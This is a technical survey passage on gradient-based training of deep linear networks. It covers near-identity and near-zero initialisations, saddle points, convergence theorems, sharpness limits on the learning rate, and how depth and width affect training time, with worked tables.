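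For θ = 180 degrees, the line from 1 to −1 goes through zero, and p stops there. The table shows how training with ten layers slows down as θ approaches 180 degrees.

| Target angle | Closest distance of p to zero | Smallest size of each layer, \|w\| | Time until the loss is 1% of its initial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.707 | 0.966 | 0.35 |
| 170° | 0.087 | 0.783 | 2.5 |
| 179° | 0.0087 | 0.622 | 16 |
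| 179.9° | 0.00087 | 0.494 | 103 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 (in the limit) | Never |

The condition for power projection, uᵀΦu > 0, excludes rotations of 90 degrees or more, though plain gradient flow easily learns a 90-degree rotation. For acute angles, the projection is unnecessary in gradient flow because the straight path never leaves the permitted set. In this family of targets, gradient flow fails only at 180 degrees, and it can still learn a rotation a tenth of a degree away from that, though slowly.

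### Rotating the start a little

Changing the start has the same effect as changing the target. Suppose layer j starts as a rotation by a small random angle δ_j, and the target is the half-turn. The flow for one layer, divided by the layer itself, is

(dw_j/dt)/w_j = −p̄(p − c)/|w_j|².

All layers start with size 1, so the right-hand side is the same for every layer and remains so throughout training. The layers therefore shrink, grow and turn together, and p again moves in a straight line, this time from e^{iΔ} to −1, where Δ is the sum of the δ_j. The line's distance from zero is |sin(Δ/2)|, so training reaches the target unless the angles cancel exactly.

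If Δ is positive, every layer turns by a further (180° − Δ)/L, and if it is negative, every layer turns in the opposite direction. The initial angles δ_j remain in the final layers, so the solution is near the identity only if these angles are of order 1/L.

Starting with a total angle of 1 degree leaves 179 degrees to cover, so training takes as long as it does for the 179-degree target in the table. With ten layers and independent angles of standard deviation 0.001 radians, Δ is typically about 0.18 degrees and training takes about 64 units of time. Each tenfold reduction in the noise makes training take about six times as long. Bartlett and colleagues note more generally that, by continuity, training that starts very close to the identity must converge very slowly for targets where starting exactly at the identity fails.

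If random changes affect only the sizes of the layers, so that each starts as a slightly different positive multiple of I, no layer can turn, and P can reach −I only by passing through zero. Two layers that start at 1.01I and 0.99I end at 1.01I and −0.99I. This is a global minimum, but the second layer is at distance 1.99 from the identity. With more layers this route becomes very slow, because all of them shrink towards zero before the smallest one changes sign. A lower bound by Ohad Shamir, covered in the next sections, makes this precise for layers that are single numbers.

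When sizes and angles both vary, smaller layers turn faster, as the equation above shows. In the ten-layer example with Δ = 1 degree, the layers never shrink below about 0.62, so 1% differences in size have little effect and each layer turns by almost the same amount. With two layers, the sizes fall to about 0.09, and the same differences can cause one layer to do most of the turning.

Full matrix noise is harder to analyse. Wu and colleagues trained six-layer networks on the target −I from a near-identity start with Gaussian noise of variance 1/(dL) in each entry. All five runs moved towards a saddle, and only two escaped within the allotted steps, after which they converged quickly. Marion and Chizat proved convergence from a noisy near-identity start without requiring very wide layers, but their theorem covers only networks with a single output.

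### Starting the last layer at zero

Wu and colleagues' other starting point, which they call the zero-asymmetric initialisation, sets W_L to zero and all other layers to the identity. It avoids the saddle.

Wendin and Altafini note that at a saddle, at least two layers are zero in every direction the network has not learned. When training starts at the identity, a negative eigenvalue drives all L layers towards zero together. The new initialization has only one zero layer, and the others cannot shrink.

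This follows from the conservation of W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ under gradient flow. The first L − 1 layers are balanced with one another, so they always have the same singular values. Between the last two layers, the conserved matrix is −I, which gives

W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ = I + W_LᵀW_L.

If s is a singular value of the last layer, each of the other layers therefore has the singular value √(1 + s²). None of their singular values can fall below 1. Their product B = W_{L−1} ⋯ W_1 satisfies

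BBᵀ = (I + W_LᵀW_L)^{L−1},

so it never shrinks a vector either. The gradient for the last layer is (P − Φ)Bᵀ, whose norm is at least that of the error. The last layer alone is therefore enough to guarantee the rate of e^{−2t} mentioned earlier.

#### Where the last layer ends

The same identity determines the solution. A singular value σ of the target and the corresponding singular value s of the last layer satisfy

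σ² = s²(1 + s²)^{L−1}.

For a fixed σ, s must shrink with depth, roughly like √((log L)/L). The last layer therefore tends to zero, and its distance from the identity is at least 1 − s. As a result, the solution is not near the identity for any target, even those that training from the ordinary identity start fits with layers near the identity.

For a rotation or reflection Φ, the last layer is sΦ and all the others are √(1 + s²)I. Only the last layer rotates or reflects the input, and the others just scale it up to compensate for the last layer's small size. The table gives the values for Φ = −I.

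| Depth L | Size of the first L − 1 layers | Size s of the last layer | Distance of the last layer from I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.272 | 0.786 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.094 | 0.444 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 1.017 | 0.186 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.003 | 0.073 | 1.07 |

Even the first L − 1 layers do not quite meet the definition of identity-like. Their distance from the identity is about (log L)/(2L), and the product of this distance and the depth grows from 0.94 at depth 10 to 2.6 at depth 1,000.

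#### Finite steps

For gradient descent, Wu and colleagues prove that the loss falls by a factor of at least 1 − η/2 per step if

η ≤ min{1/(4L³φ⁶), 1/(144L²φ⁴)}, with φ = max{2‖Φ‖_F, 3/√L, 1}.

Gradient descent therefore reaches a loss of ε in O(L³ log(1/ε)) steps. The factor L³ arises because each step changes the conserved matrices by an amount of order η², and the total change has to stay below about 1/L³ for the proof to work. The theorem still holds with small random noise in the initial weights, provided the noise stays within the same limit.

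For a ten-layer network with target −I in the plane, the permitted learning rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and a hundredfold reduction in loss takes up to 19 million steps. Actual training is much faster. When Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each depth L, the number of steps needed to reach a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ grew roughly as √L for −I and as L for random Gaussian targets.

A reviewer of the paper by Wu and colleagues suggested two variations. Any other layer could be the zero layer. And if the remaining layers start at αI with α > 1, the guaranteed rate under gradient flow rises from e^{−2t} to

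e^{−2α^{2(L−1)}t}.

With ten layers and α = 1.1, the exponent grows from 2 to about 11. This does little to help gradient descent, because the initial curvature grows by the same factor and the learning rate has to shrink to match.

### Fixed matrices at both ends

In the networks of Zou and colleagues, the square layers start at the identity, between a fixed input matrix F and a fixed output matrix G. For whitened data, their theorem requires

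σ_min(F)²σ_min(G)² / (‖F‖‖G‖) ≥ C √(ℓ(0) − ℓ*),

where ℓ(0) is the initial loss, ℓ* is the lowest possible loss and C is 4√(2e³), about 25. Gradient descent then converges at a linear rate, and the proof keeps every hidden layer within 0.5/L of the identity throughout. The hidden layers of the solution are therefore identity-like for any target that meets the condition.

When F and G are both the identity, the condition requires the target to be close to the identity, as in the first theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. For other targets, the condition may never hold, however large G is. A larger G makes small changes in the hidden layers have a larger effect on the output, but it also enlarges the network's initial output GFx, and usually the initial loss with it, so both sides of the inequality grow together.

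Choosing F and G so that GF = 0 solves this problem. The design described earlier does this, because G reads from a part of the hidden vector that F leaves at zero, and then multiplies by α. The initial output is zero for every α, so the initial loss is ½‖Φ‖_F² and α can be as large as necessary.

For the reflection diag(1, −1), which has no identity-like solution with 2 × 2 layers, α = 25.4 is enough. With the learning rate used in the proof, each step then reduces the loss by at least 12.9%, so a hundredfold reduction takes at most 34 steps at any depth. Training is this fast partly because there is a solution with each hidden layer only 0.04/L from the identity, and over such short distances the output depends almost linearly on the weights.

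Random Gaussian end matrices also satisfy the condition with high probability if the network is wide enough. The required width grows with the number of outputs, the rank of the data and the square of the data's condition number, but not with depth. The result extends to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples. For n examples and batches of size b, the required width grows by a further factor of about (n/b)², and the guarantee holds with probability at least one half.

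A trainable output layer that starts at zero learns the rotation or reflection in the target and ends far from the identity. If the input and output layers are both fixed, the hidden layers have to fit the target, but they can do so by moving very little when the fixed matrices are large enough.

### Residual layers made of two factors

Zhang and Peyré (2026) extend their theorem on two-layer networks to deep residual networks. Each of the L layers now contains a small two-layer network of its own:

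W_j = I + M_j/L, with M_j = V_jU_jᵀ/n.

U_j and V_j are the trainable matrices, and n is the width inside the layer. Both matrices can start at substantial random values while W_j is still close to the identity. The factor 1/L also makes the gradients shrink like 1/L, so in the theorem the speed of gradient flow is multiplied by L (and by n) to make different depths comparable. Peyré recommends the same normalisation for comparing training times across depths.

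In the two-layer theorem, a positive gap in a certain matrix spectrum guaranteed convergence, and gradient flow conserved this gap. The same holds for each residual layer separately. Layer j has its own gap g_j, which depends only on the initial U_j and V_j. If the error that reaches the layer through the rest of the network is Ẽ_j, the loss falls at a rate of at least

(1/L) Σ g_j‖Ẽ_j‖².

The gaps do not control the size of Ẽ_j, which depends on the product of all the other layers. For this the theorem needs an assumption about the whole course of training, namely that the spectral norm of every M_j stays at or below some number B < L. No layer then shrinks a vector to less than 1 − B/L times its length. If ḡ is the average initial gap and each layer starts with full-rank weights in the sense of the two-layer theorem, the excess loss falls at least as fast as

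exp(−2κḡ(1 − B/L)^{2(L−1)} t),

where κ is 1 for the squared loss on whitened data. For a fixed B, the factor (1 − B/L)^{2(L−1)} tends to e^{−2B} as the depth grows, so the rate does not vanish in very deep networks.

The assumption holds for the quarter-turn. Suppose every layer starts with M_j = 0 and a gap of 2, with the two factors equally large in all directions. P again moves in a straight line, and in the limit of infinite depth the size of M_j grows from 0 to π/2 without exceeding it. With B = π/2, the theorem guarantees that the loss falls at least as fast as e^{−0.17t}, while the exact path shows that it falls at least as fast as e^{−2t}.

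#### Targets that reverse orientation

If B < L, every layer lies within distance 1 of the identity, so every layer and P have positive determinants. At a fixed depth, the bound also keeps P away from singular matrices, so P cannot converge to a matrix with a negative determinant. If the target has a negative determinant, meaning that it reverses orientation, training cannot both satisfy the bound and converge to the target.

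Zhang and Peyré analyze the case where each layer is a single number and the target is −1. Every M_j starts at 0, so the initial gap is 2 at every depth L. During training, all the M_j fall together towards −L, so the layers 1 + M_j/L approach zero and the loss approaches ½. No bound B < L on |M_j| therefore holds throughout training, even though the initial gap doesn't grow with depth. In the continuous-depth limit, M_j falls without bound.

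A positive determinant does not guarantee the bound either. The half-turn in the plane has determinant 1, but the same calculation applies to it if every M_j starts at zero and all layers have equal factors, because the layers then remain multiples of I.

The bound is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. With the target 0 and the same start, the M_j also fall towards −L, but the loss tends to zero because the product tends to 0, which is now the target.

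## Training that starts near zero

A network with small random layers starts close to the saddle where every layer is zero. If it has two layers, gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every start. For three or more layers, nobody has proved this in general, although the known theorems leave few places where training could get stuck. Deep networks can stay near the saddle at zero for millions of units of time. They then learn the largest singular values of the target first. At the end of training, their layers are usually far from the identity, even when the target has identity-like solutions.

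"Almost every" means all starts except a set of zero volume, which Gaussian random weights avoid with probability one.

### What holds for almost every start

Chitour, Liao and Couillet conjectured in *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks* (2018) that gradient flow reaches a global minimum at any depth, for almost every data set and almost every starting point. They proved the two-layer case and called the general claim the overfitting conjecture, because the global minimum is the ordinary least-squares solution, which can overfit.

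*Learning Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Bah, Rauhut and colleagues, 2019) proves that gradient flow converges for any depth and any widths, provided that the inputs have an invertible second-moment matrix. The proof rules out the layers growing without bound while their product stays finite, and the weights drifting forever among critical points.

The loss never rises, which keeps P bounded. To bound the layers too, Bah and colleagues use the conserved matrices D_j = W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ. In the product PPᵀ, they replace W_1W_1ᵀ by W_2ᵀW_2 − D_1 and continue upwards in the same way, which gives

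PPᵀ = (W_LW_Lᵀ)^L + terms of degree at most 2L − 2 in the layers.

The leading term has degree 2L, so if the layers became very large, it would outgrow the other terms and P would become large as well. The layers therefore stay bounded. Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved that a bounded gradient flow converges to a single critical point if the loss is an analytic function. The squared loss of a linear network is a polynomial, and therefore analytic, so the layers converge to a single critical point.

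Bah and colleagues also prove that, from almost every starting point, P converges to the best rank-k approximation of the target for some k. For two layers, k is the largest rank that the target and the layer widths allow, so the limit is a global minimum. For three or more layers, the proof does not determine k.

For the target diag(3, 1), the theorem leaves three possible limits: the zero matrix, diag(3, 0) and the target itself. It excludes diag(0, 1), where the network has learned the smaller singular value but not the larger one. For a target with ten distinct nonzero singular values, it leaves 11 of the 1,024 possible end-to-end matrices at critical points.

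Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, extend both results to gradient descent with suitable step sizes. Finite steps change the matrices D_j, but the paper shows that these changes stay bounded. The largest allowed step size does not shrink exponentially with depth. They too conjecture that k always takes its largest value, but prove this only for two layers.

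### Why non-strict saddles block the proof

The usual argument that gradient descent avoids saddles works only for strict saddles, which have a direction of negative curvature. Almost any displacement along that direction grows, so only starting points on a lower-dimensional surface flow into the saddle, and such a surface has zero volume. The argument also holds for saddles that are not isolated.

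The starting points from which gradient flow converges to a non-strict saddle can fill a region of positive volume. For example, the first and second derivatives of f(x) = x³ vanish at zero, which is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Gradient flow follows dx/dt = −3x², so it converges to zero from every start with x > 0.

Nguegnang and colleagues explain that the proof doesn't extend beyond two layers because, with three or more, a network that has learned only the k largest singular values can be at a non-strict saddle. A complete proof therefore has to use a more specific property of linear networks.

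When each layer is a single number, the conserved quantities show that gradient flow from random weights reaches a global minimum with probability one, at any depth. Random weights w_1, ..., w_L have different absolute values with probability one. Gradient flow keeps the differences w_i² − w_j² constant, so no two weights can be zero at the same time, even in the limit. But at every saddle at least two of the weights are zero. Since the flow converges to a critical point, it must converge to a global minimum.

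For matrices, the same idea excludes only some saddles. Suppose a network has three d × d layers and an invertible target with distinct singular values. At a non-strict saddle where P has rank r, all three layers have rank r, so D_1 has rank at most 2r. If the layers are initialized randomly, D_1 starts with full rank, and gradient flow conserves D_1, so r must be at least d/2. With 100 × 100 layers, the network can get stuck only after it has learned at least the 50 largest singular values.

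Training is certain to converge from some starting weights at any depth. Wendin and Altafini prove that the loss falls exponentially if the layer widths rise to a widest layer and then fall, and if the conserved matrices have enough eigenvalues of suitable signs. With scalar layers, their condition requires the sizes of the starting weights to decrease up to some layer and increase after it, so no layer except that one can reach zero.

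Networks with a single output are also easier, because P = 0 at all their saddles. If one layer starts at zero and the others are random, the loss starts at the same value it has at the saddles, but the gradient is not zero. The loss therefore drops below that value immediately and never returns to it, and the only critical points with lower loss are the global minima. The near-zero theorem by Marion and Chizat covers this initialization.

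### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers come closer to the missing theorem in several ways, but none proves it. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) shows that certain sets of starting points attracted to a non-strict saddle have zero volume. One of its results requires the saddle to be an isolated critical point, so it does not apply directly to linear networks with three or more layers, where no critical point is isolated.

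The two-layer convergence theorem of Zhang and Peyré also applies to small random weights if the network is wide enough, but the convergence rate it guarantees is proportional to their variance. For a wide network with one input, one output, target 1 and uncorrelated initial weights of variance 0.01, the theorem guarantees that the loss falls a hundredfold within about 115 units of the theorem's normalised time. The exact equation for this case gives 3.7 units. The bound is loose because it assumes the initial speed throughout, while the network speeds up as its weights grow.

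Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, turn to training on random batches of examples. They add the penalty

λ(½ Σ‖W_j‖²)^β with β ≥ L

to the loss and let the step sizes shrink to zero at a suitable rate. They then show that the weights stay bounded and that, over any fixed stretch of time, the path comes ever closer to gradient flow. The weights therefore approach the set of critical points with probability one.

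This penalty differs from ordinary weight decay, which has β = 1. Near the origin, the penalty is of order 2L or higher in the weights, while the part of the loss that pulls the weights away from the origin is of order L. The penalty therefore does not make the origin a local minimum, whereas weight decay does for three or more layers. The theorem still does not rule out convergence to saddles. Without the penalty, even whether the weights stay bounded is an open problem. The introduction of the 2026 paper summarises the earlier theorems as showing convergence to global minima from almost all starting points, which is too strong for three or more layers.

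### How long the first plateau lasts

None of the almost-every-start theorems says how long training takes. The singular-value equation does, for balanced layers whose product has the same singular vectors as the target. Let w be the singular value of each layer in one of these directions, and s the corresponding singular value of the target. Since the singular value of P is w^L, the equation becomes

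dw/dt = w^{L−1}(s − w^L).

While w^L is small, the last factor is almost s. With two layers, w then grows exponentially and needs about (1/s) log(1/w_0) units of time to grow from w_0 to around 1. With three or more layers, the time is about

1/((L − 2) s w_0^{L−2}).

The table compares this estimate with the exact solution for s = 1 and layers that start at 0.1.

| Depth L | Estimated plateau | Exact time until P reaches 10% of the target | Further time until it reaches 90% |
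|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 50 | 49 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 1.0 |

The ten-layer network spends about 12.5 million units of time with almost no visible progress and then learns the target in about one unit.

Starting the weights at 0.05 instead of 0.1 keeps a ten-layer network near zero 256 times as long, but adds only 0.7 units of time for a two-layer network.

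With square layers, the determinant of the product P has the opposite sign from the target's in about half of all random starts. Exactly balanced layers could never change this sign, but random layers are slightly unbalanced, so one singular value of P can pass through zero and the sign can change. This change takes extra time. With two scalar layers and a target of 1, the product reaches one half after 2.3 units of time from (0.1, 0.1) and after 4.6 from (0.1, −0.12). However, a near-zero start can learn reflections such as diag(1, −1), which gradient flow never reaches when all layers start at the identity.

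### One singular value at a time

The plateau is shorter for larger singular values of the target, so the network learns these first. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli derived this behaviour in 2013. For two layers, the singular value σ of P follows a logistic curve, given in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* as

σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ(0) − 1)e^{−2st}).

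If the target is diag(3, 1) and every layer starts at 0.1I, a two-layer network has learned half of the singular value 3 after 0.95 units of time and half of the singular value 1 after 2.3. These transitions overlap, so the loss curve has no clear step. With four layers, the corresponding times are about 17 and 50, while each transition takes only a unit or two. The loss stays near 5, its value at the saddle with P = 0, and then drops to 0.5, its value at the saddle with P = diag(3, 0). It stays there for about 30 units before dropping to zero.

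This calculation assumes layers already aligned with the target. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* analyzes ordinary Gaussian layers multiplied by a small number α, in the limit as α tends to zero. The result requires the largest singular value of the loss gradient at P = 0 to be unique. For whitened data and the squared loss, this is the largest singular value of the target. Under this condition, the flow leaves the origin along the path of a network with a single hidden unit per layer, embedded in the wider network by a random rotation of each hidden basis. It then comes close to a saddle where every layer has rank one.

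The theorem gives this result with probability one for two or three layers, and with probability at least one half for deeper networks. One half of the starts are easy because of a symmetry. Near the origin, the loss is approximately

½‖Φ‖² − ⟨Φ, P⟩,

where ⟨Φ, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Reversing the sign of one layer reverses the second term. For one of the two signs, the loss therefore begins below its value at the origin, and the flow cannot end there. For the other sign, the flow could in principle run into a non-strict saddle, and the paper excludes this only for up to three layers. It conjectures that the probability is one at every depth.

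The theorem does not cover rotations or −I as targets, because all their singular values are 1, so there is no unique largest one. In the aligned case, the singular-value equation predicts that the network learns all directions of such a target at the same time.

#### The later saddles

The same paper conjectures that training continues through saddles of rank two, rank three and so on until it reaches a global minimum. Training would then work like a greedy search that first fits the best network of width one, then adds a second hidden unit per layer, and stops at the lowest rank that solves the problem.

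There are two obstacles to a proof. First, the flow could approach the rank-one saddle from a direction that keeps it from escaping in the expected way. The Gaussian start makes such directions improbable at the origin, but the path to the next saddle is no longer random in the same sense. Second, the loss near the later saddles curves upwards in some directions, while its lower-order derivatives vanish in the directions of escape, so the analysis of the origin does not apply there.

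The experiments agree with the conjecture. A network with four layers of width 100, trained on known entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three, went through three plateaus. In another experiment, networks were trained to fill in a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries. Networks with very small initial weights predicted the missing entries closely. Those with larger initial weights ended with almost full rank and predicted them no better than a network that always outputs zero.

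The paper places the boundary for a "very small" initialization at a standard deviation of about 1/√w, where w is the width of the hidden layers. As the width grows, an initialization well below this scale comes close to a saddle, and one well above it comes close to a global minimum.

#### Noise from random batches

The noise in stochastic gradient descent does little to push a linear network off a plateau, because it almost disappears there, as the gradient does.

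*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* derives its strength for balanced and aligned layers and whitened Gaussian inputs. If the targets contain no noise of their own, the random part of the motion of σ has standard deviation

√(2η/b) · Lσ^{2−2/L}(s − σ)

over one unit of time, with the rate held fixed. Here η is the learning rate and b the batch size. The expression after the dot is the speed under gradient flow. With η = 0.01 and b = 32, the noise is therefore about 2.5% of the systematic motion, on the plateau as much as anywhere else. It is strongest when σ changes fastest, at s/2 for two layers and 0.6s for four. Once the network has learned the singular value, the noise vanishes.

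In experiments with a six-layer network, stochastic gradient descent learned all five of the target's singular values in decreasing order, as gradient descent did, but took longer. The layers were not exactly balanced or aligned, so the order does not seem to depend on exact balance or alignment. Errors in the training targets add noise that remains at the end of training. For s = 1, the final singular value then fluctuates around the target with a variance proportional to the depth and to η/b.

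### The layers at the end

The final layers depend on the rank of the target. For example, consider a target with only two nonzero singular values, 3 and 1, and a network with four layers of size 100 × 100. In the limit as the initial weights go to zero, the conjectured path ends with layers of rank two. Each layer has singular values 3^{1/4} (about 1.32) and 1, and its other 98 singular values are zero. Such layers are singular, so their distance from the identity is at least 1 at any depth.

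Marion and Chizat find near-rank-one layers in networks with a single output without needing this limit. They also show that each layer's main output direction lines up with the next layer's main input direction, so the signal passes through each layer along a single direction.

When the target is invertible and the layers have equal width, the final layers are approximately balanced. In a deep network, each layer is therefore close to a rotation or a reflection, but not necessarily to the identity.

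The random initial weights determine the rotation or reflection. Gaussian weights have the same distribution after any rotation or reflection of a hidden basis, and under gradient flow, changing the initial basis this way changes the final basis in the same way. The final hidden bases are therefore as random as the initial ones, and training does not bring neighbouring bases closer together.

When a network has ten scalar layers whose product should equal 1, training ends with each layer near 1 or −1, and an even number of them near −1. The 512 possible sign patterns are equally likely, and only one has every layer near 1.

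The chance is far smaller with 2 × 2 layers. If the target is the identity, nine of the ten final layers are close to independent, uniformly random rotations or reflections. Each has about a 5% chance of lying within π/10 of the identity, so the chance that all nine do is about 2 × 10⁻¹². A network that starts exactly at the identity fits this target before any training.

### Sharpness and the largest usable learning rate

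These solutions are about as flat as possible, although they are not identity-like. Flatness matters because gradient descent is stable only where the sharpness is at most about 2/η.

For scalar layers with target 1, the sharpness at a minimum is

1/w_1² + ⋯ + 1/w_L².

The product of the weights is 1, so the product of these L terms is also 1, and their sum is at least L. The sum equals L exactly when all weights have size 1. Even the flattest minimum becomes sharper as depth grows, because the same small change in every layer has a larger effect on the product.

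Marion and Chizat prove the general version for regression with a single output. Let v be the vector that defines the least-squares solution. For the loss with the factor ½, the lowest sharpness among all global minima lies between

aL‖v‖^{2−2/L} and ‖v‖^{2−2/L} √((2L − 1)Λ² + (L − 1)²a²).

Here a is the mean square of the inputs along the direction of v, and Λ is the largest eigenvalue of their second-moment matrix. For whitened data, a and Λ are both 1, so the two bounds coincide and the lowest sharpness is L‖v‖^{2−2/L}. If v also has length 1, the learning rate must be below about 0.2 at depth 10 and below about 0.02 at depth 100.

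The paper also shows that gradient flow from a suitable near-zero start reaches a final sharpness at most a constant times the lowest possible value, assuming more examples than input coordinates and an invertible second-moment matrix. The constant depends mainly on how unevenly the inputs are spread across directions, and not on width or depth. The bound holds because approximate balance gives all layers nearly the same norm, close to the smallest that can fit the data.

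They prove a similar bound for their near-identity start, if the initial loss is not too large. The two starts therefore lead to minima of comparable sharpness, although the final layers are nearly rank one after the start near zero and close to the identity after the near-identity start.

In experiments at several depths, gradient descent succeeded below a critical learning rate and failed above it. This critical rate matched the limit predicted from the lowest possible sharpness, and it did not depend on the scale of the initial weights. With small initial weights, the final sharpness was fairly close to its lowest possible value, whatever the learning rate. With larger initial weights, the final sharpness was higher and levelled off at 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Some successful runs began with a sharpness well above 2/η.

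Training takes more steps to cross a long plateau because a constant learning rate must be small enough to remain stable at the solution. When ten scalar layers start at 0.1 with target 1, the initial sharpness is only about 10⁻⁸, so very large steps would be stable near the start. At the solution the sharpness is about 10, which limits a constant learning rate to about 0.2. At that rate, the plateau of 12.5 million units of time takes more than 60 million steps.

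Low sharpness does not favour identity-like solutions either. Rotating or reflecting the hidden bases leaves every eigenvalue of the Hessian unchanged, so an identity-like solution has the same sharpness as any solution these changes produce from it, including those whose layers are far from the identity.

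## How depth and width change training time

Extra layers can make a linear network exponentially slower to train, leave the number of training steps unchanged, or speed training up. Theorems support all three outcomes, under different conditions on layer width, starting weights, the loss and the data. The results also seem to conflict partly because some are stated in steps of gradient descent and others in time under gradient flow.

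### Chains of single numbers

The strongest evidence that depth slows training is a proof by Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, that gradient descent can need a number of steps exponential in the depth L when each layer is a single number. The result requires the loss to increase with the product w_1 ⋯ w_L wherever the product is above −½, and to stay a fixed amount above its minimum there. The squared loss with target −1 meets both conditions. If the product starts above −½, training has to push it below −½ to get close to the minimum loss.

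One version of the theorem uses Xavier initialisation, a standard scheme that draws the entries of a d × d layer with mean zero and variance 1/d. A scalar layer (d = 1) then has variance 1, so individual weights are not small, but the product of many weights usually is. A Gaussian weight with variance 1 has an average absolute value of 0.80, so the product of 100 such weights has an average absolute value of about 10⁻¹⁰, and a typical product is closer to 10⁻²⁸ in absolute value. The mean square of the product is 1 at every depth, but only because rare draws give enormous values.

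The gradient for each layer contains the product of the other L − 1 layers, so it is exponentially small too. Shamir's main technical step is to show that the gradient stays this small throughout a neighbourhood of the starting point. Gradient descent therefore needs exponentially many steps to leave the neighbourhood, except with exponentially small probability. This holds even if the learning rate grows exponentially with depth, provided it grows slowly enough.

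The other version covers near-identity starts, where every weight begins within L^{−c} of 1 for some constant c > 0, and the product of the weights begins between two positive constants. Gradient descent again takes a number of steps exponential in L for any learning rate below a constant. The sign of the target matters here, because Bartlett and colleagues prove fast convergence from the exact identity for positive targets.

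The delay occurs because gradient flow conserves the difference between the squares of any two weights. Suppose the target is −1, one layer's weight starts at 0.95 and all the others start at 1.05. The weights fall together until the smallest one passes through zero. Its square initially differs from each of the others by 0.2, so when it reaches zero, the other weights have shrunk to √0.2, or about 0.45. The smallest weight then moves at a speed of about 0.45^{L−1}. Getting past zero takes about 570 units of time with ten layers and about 1.2 million with twenty. The crossing is even slower if the weights start closer together.

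Shamir also proves a nearly matching upper bound for the squared loss with a negative target. If the starting weights have sufficiently different sizes, gradient descent converges within a number of steps exponential in L, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

These theorems do not cover matrices, so Shamir ran experiments with 25 × 25 layers, depths from 2 to 8 and the target −I. They suggested the same exponential growth in training time for both Xavier and near-identity initialization. In 25 dimensions −I has determinant −1, so at least one near-identity layer has to become singular on the way to it, just as the scalar chain has to pass through zero. Shamir stresses that the results don't rule out efficient training of deep linear networks in general. A proof of efficient training would have to use wider layers, a different initialization or a different algorithm.

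### Wide layers average out the randomness

Width helps because a wide random layer changes a vector's length much less erratically than a single random number does. A Gaussian layer of width m, with entries of variance 1/m, leaves the squared length of a vector unchanged on average. The logarithm of the squared length, however, falls by about 1/m per layer, with random fluctuations of size √(2/m). After L layers, the typical fall is L/m, with fluctuations of size √(2L/m). At width 100, ten layers typically shrink the squared length by about 10%, while a thousand layers shrink it by a factor of more than 20,000. The ratio of depth to width therefore determines whether signals and gradients vanish.

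Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent from a Gaussian start converges efficiently if the hidden width is at least of order

L r κ³ k,

ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the size of the target. Here r is the rank of the input data, κ is the condition number of their second-moment matrix and k is the number of outputs. With the largest learning rate in the theorem, each step reduces the excess loss by at least a factor of 1 − 1/(12κ). For whitened data, a hundredfold reduction takes at most 53 steps at any depth.

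This rate matches that of ordinary linear regression up to a constant. All L layers change at once, so the output moves about L times as fast as it would if only one layer changed. The learning rate therefore has to be L times smaller to keep training stable, and the two factors of L cancel in the number of steps. But in gradient-flow time, the deeper network is L times as fast.

#### Orthogonal starts

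If every hidden layer starts as a random orthogonal matrix, it preserves lengths exactly, so no fluctuations accumulate across layers. In *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020) prove that the required width then doesn't depend on the depth, though it still depends on the data, the target and the number of outputs. With the largest learning rate their theorem allows, each step multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − 1/(4κ). For whitened data, where κ = 1, a hundredfold reduction therefore takes at most 17 steps.

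They also show that, with Gaussian starts, width must grow almost in proportion to depth for training to be fast. Suppose no layer is wider than about L^{1−γ} for some γ between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 0.9, the loss stays within 20% of its value for an all-zero output throughout the first e^{cL^γ} steps, where c is a positive constant. For widths of order √L, the exponent is proportional to √L. This result extends Shamir's result for Xavier starts to matrices. Together with Du and Hu's theorem, it places the boundary between slow and fast training near a width proportional to depth.

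Networks with orthogonal initialization still need some width. An orthogonal 1 × 1 matrix is 1 or −1, so the weights in an orthogonally initialized scalar chain all start with equal magnitude. Shamir notes that from such a start, gradient descent with small steps fails whenever the product of the weights initially has the wrong sign.

#### How far the layers move

During training from an orthogonal start, each layer moves by at most a constant divided by L in Frobenius norm, where the constant depends on the data and the target. This bound uses the paper's scaling, in which the layers start with singular values √m. If we rescale the layers to start with singular values of 1, the bound becomes a constant divided by L√m. The hidden layers therefore end almost exactly where they began, as random rotations or reflections. For large m, such a matrix is at a distance of almost 2 from the identity.

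We can turn this into a result about solutions near the identity by rotating or reflecting each hidden basis so that every hidden layer starts at the identity. The randomness moves into the input and output layers, and the loss curve does not change. In the new bases, the rescaled hidden layers end training within C/L of the identity, for some constant C. Zou and colleagues have a similar result for networks whose input and output matrices are random and stay fixed during training.

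In these wide networks, the weights change so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of them. Training then resembles regression, so depth neither harms it nor speeds it up.

### Speed-ups for steep losses

Arora, Cohen and Hazan show that depth can accelerate training even though it adds no new functions. In the end-to-end equation for balanced layers, the product of the weight matrices changes faster when it is already large. Their examples use losses that grow faster than the square of the error, such as its fourth power. For the squared loss, they cite an earlier analysis by Saxe and colleagues in which depth slowed training modestly.

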